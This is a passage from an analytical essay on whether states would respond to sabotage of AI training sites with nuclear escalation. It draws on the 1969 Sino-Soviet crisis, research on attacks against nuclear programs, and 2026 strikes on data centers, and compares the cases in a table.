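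China did hear about it. In September, Chinese Premier Zhou Enlai met Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin at Beijing's airport, and the two countries opened border talks on October 20. But China's leaders feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, so most of them left Beijing beforehand, and the military went on high alert.

Proponents of MAIM could point out that the threat of a preventive attack got a reluctant China to negotiate without being carried out. But Moscow had asked for much less than MAIM would. China agreed to talk about its border and kept its nuclear program. The threat also led China, which had a small, vulnerable arsenal and expected to be attacked, to go on alert. If a radar operator had made a mistake that month, the threat might look reckless today.

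The crisis also gives some support to Fearon's view of small arsenals. China had few ways to deliver its weapons and the Soviet Union was far stronger, but Soviet leaders still had to consider that a strike might miss a few missiles. They also had to consider a long conventional war with the world's most populous country, so China's weapons don't fully explain their restraint.

### When states attack nuclear programs

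In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for a general pattern across cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons.

"Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" found that states are more likely to attack another country's nuclear facilities, or consider it, when they feel highly threatened by the prospect of that country getting the bomb. Three things make this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the country seeking the bomb, and sharply different foreign policy interests. Much of this applies to the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea and disagree about Taiwan. The condition about autocracy fits China as a target, but not the United States.

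Most attacks on nuclear programs came during wars. The Allies attacked facilities linked to Germany's program in the Second World War, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the best-known exception. More recent peacetime attacks, such as Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007, also targeted countries without nuclear weapons.

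The data are therefore more useful for understanding the motive for sabotage than the victim's response. As with Stuxnet, none of the victims could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

### How much the 2026 strikes prove

In the October strikes, Ukraine openly and repeatedly attacked Russia's data centers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This disproves the simplest version of the claim that fear of war protects data centers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not hold back for fear of Ukrainian nuclear retaliation. It may have feared how NATO or China would react, or seen no military reason to go further.

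Five strikes in one war are a very small sample. If each had carried an independent 10% risk of nuclear use, there would still have been a 59% chance that none of them led to it. The strikes also weren't independent, because the same leaders made the decisions on both sides within ten days.

The table compares the main cases with an attack on a leading American or Chinese training site in peacetime. In the last column, "decisive" means the victim believed the target would determine its security for years.

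| Case | Did the victim have nuclear weapons? | Was it already fighting the attacker? | Was the target on its home territory? | Was the target decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon sites in the Gulf, 2026 | Yes, counting the United States as the victim | Yes | No | No |
| Russian data centers, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russian bombers, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| China, 1964 (no attack) | No | No | Yes | Probably |
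| China, 1969 (no attack) | Yes | Border clashes | Yes | Yes |
| Leading AI training site in peacetime | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |

The 2026 cases probably look safer than a peacetime attack would be because they happened during existing wars. Ukraine had already suffered an invasion and years of bombardment, so hitting Yandex exposed it to little additional risk. Russia could respond by doing more of what it was already doing. If China destroyed an American data center in peacetime, both governments would have to decide whether they were at war, with no established pattern to follow.

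The other large difference is Russia's position in AI. Russia lost computers that ran popular services and some second-rank AI research, and nobody thought those computers would soon give it a decisive strategic advantage. Neither the physical damage nor the stakes came close to threatening the state, so Russia's mild nuclear response fits both the view that victims respond to damage and the view that they respond to the stakes. The strikes therefore can't settle the disagreement over whether an attack on a superintelligence project would stay limited.

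### What would be a closer test

The closest test would be an attack on a site in the United States or China where a leading developer was training its most advanced AI. The attacker would have to be another nuclear power that was not at war with the victim, and the victim would have to be confident that a nuclear power was responsible. A strike of the kind Stokes discusses would qualify, as would a cyberattack that destroyed equipment and delayed the project by months. The most informative evidence would be whether the victim put its nuclear forces on alert, whether it retaliated only against AI infrastructure, and whether its leaders described the loss as a crime, an act of war or a threat to the country's survival.

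A partial test could come sooner if fighting with Iran resumed and Iran destroyed an American developer's main training site in the Gulf. The United States would then have lost something far more valuable than the cloud services it lost in March. A much harsher response than the one in March would suggest that the response depends more on what is at stake than on the physical damage. It would not show how the United States would respond to the same loss in Texas, or how much more cautious it would be if the attacker were China.
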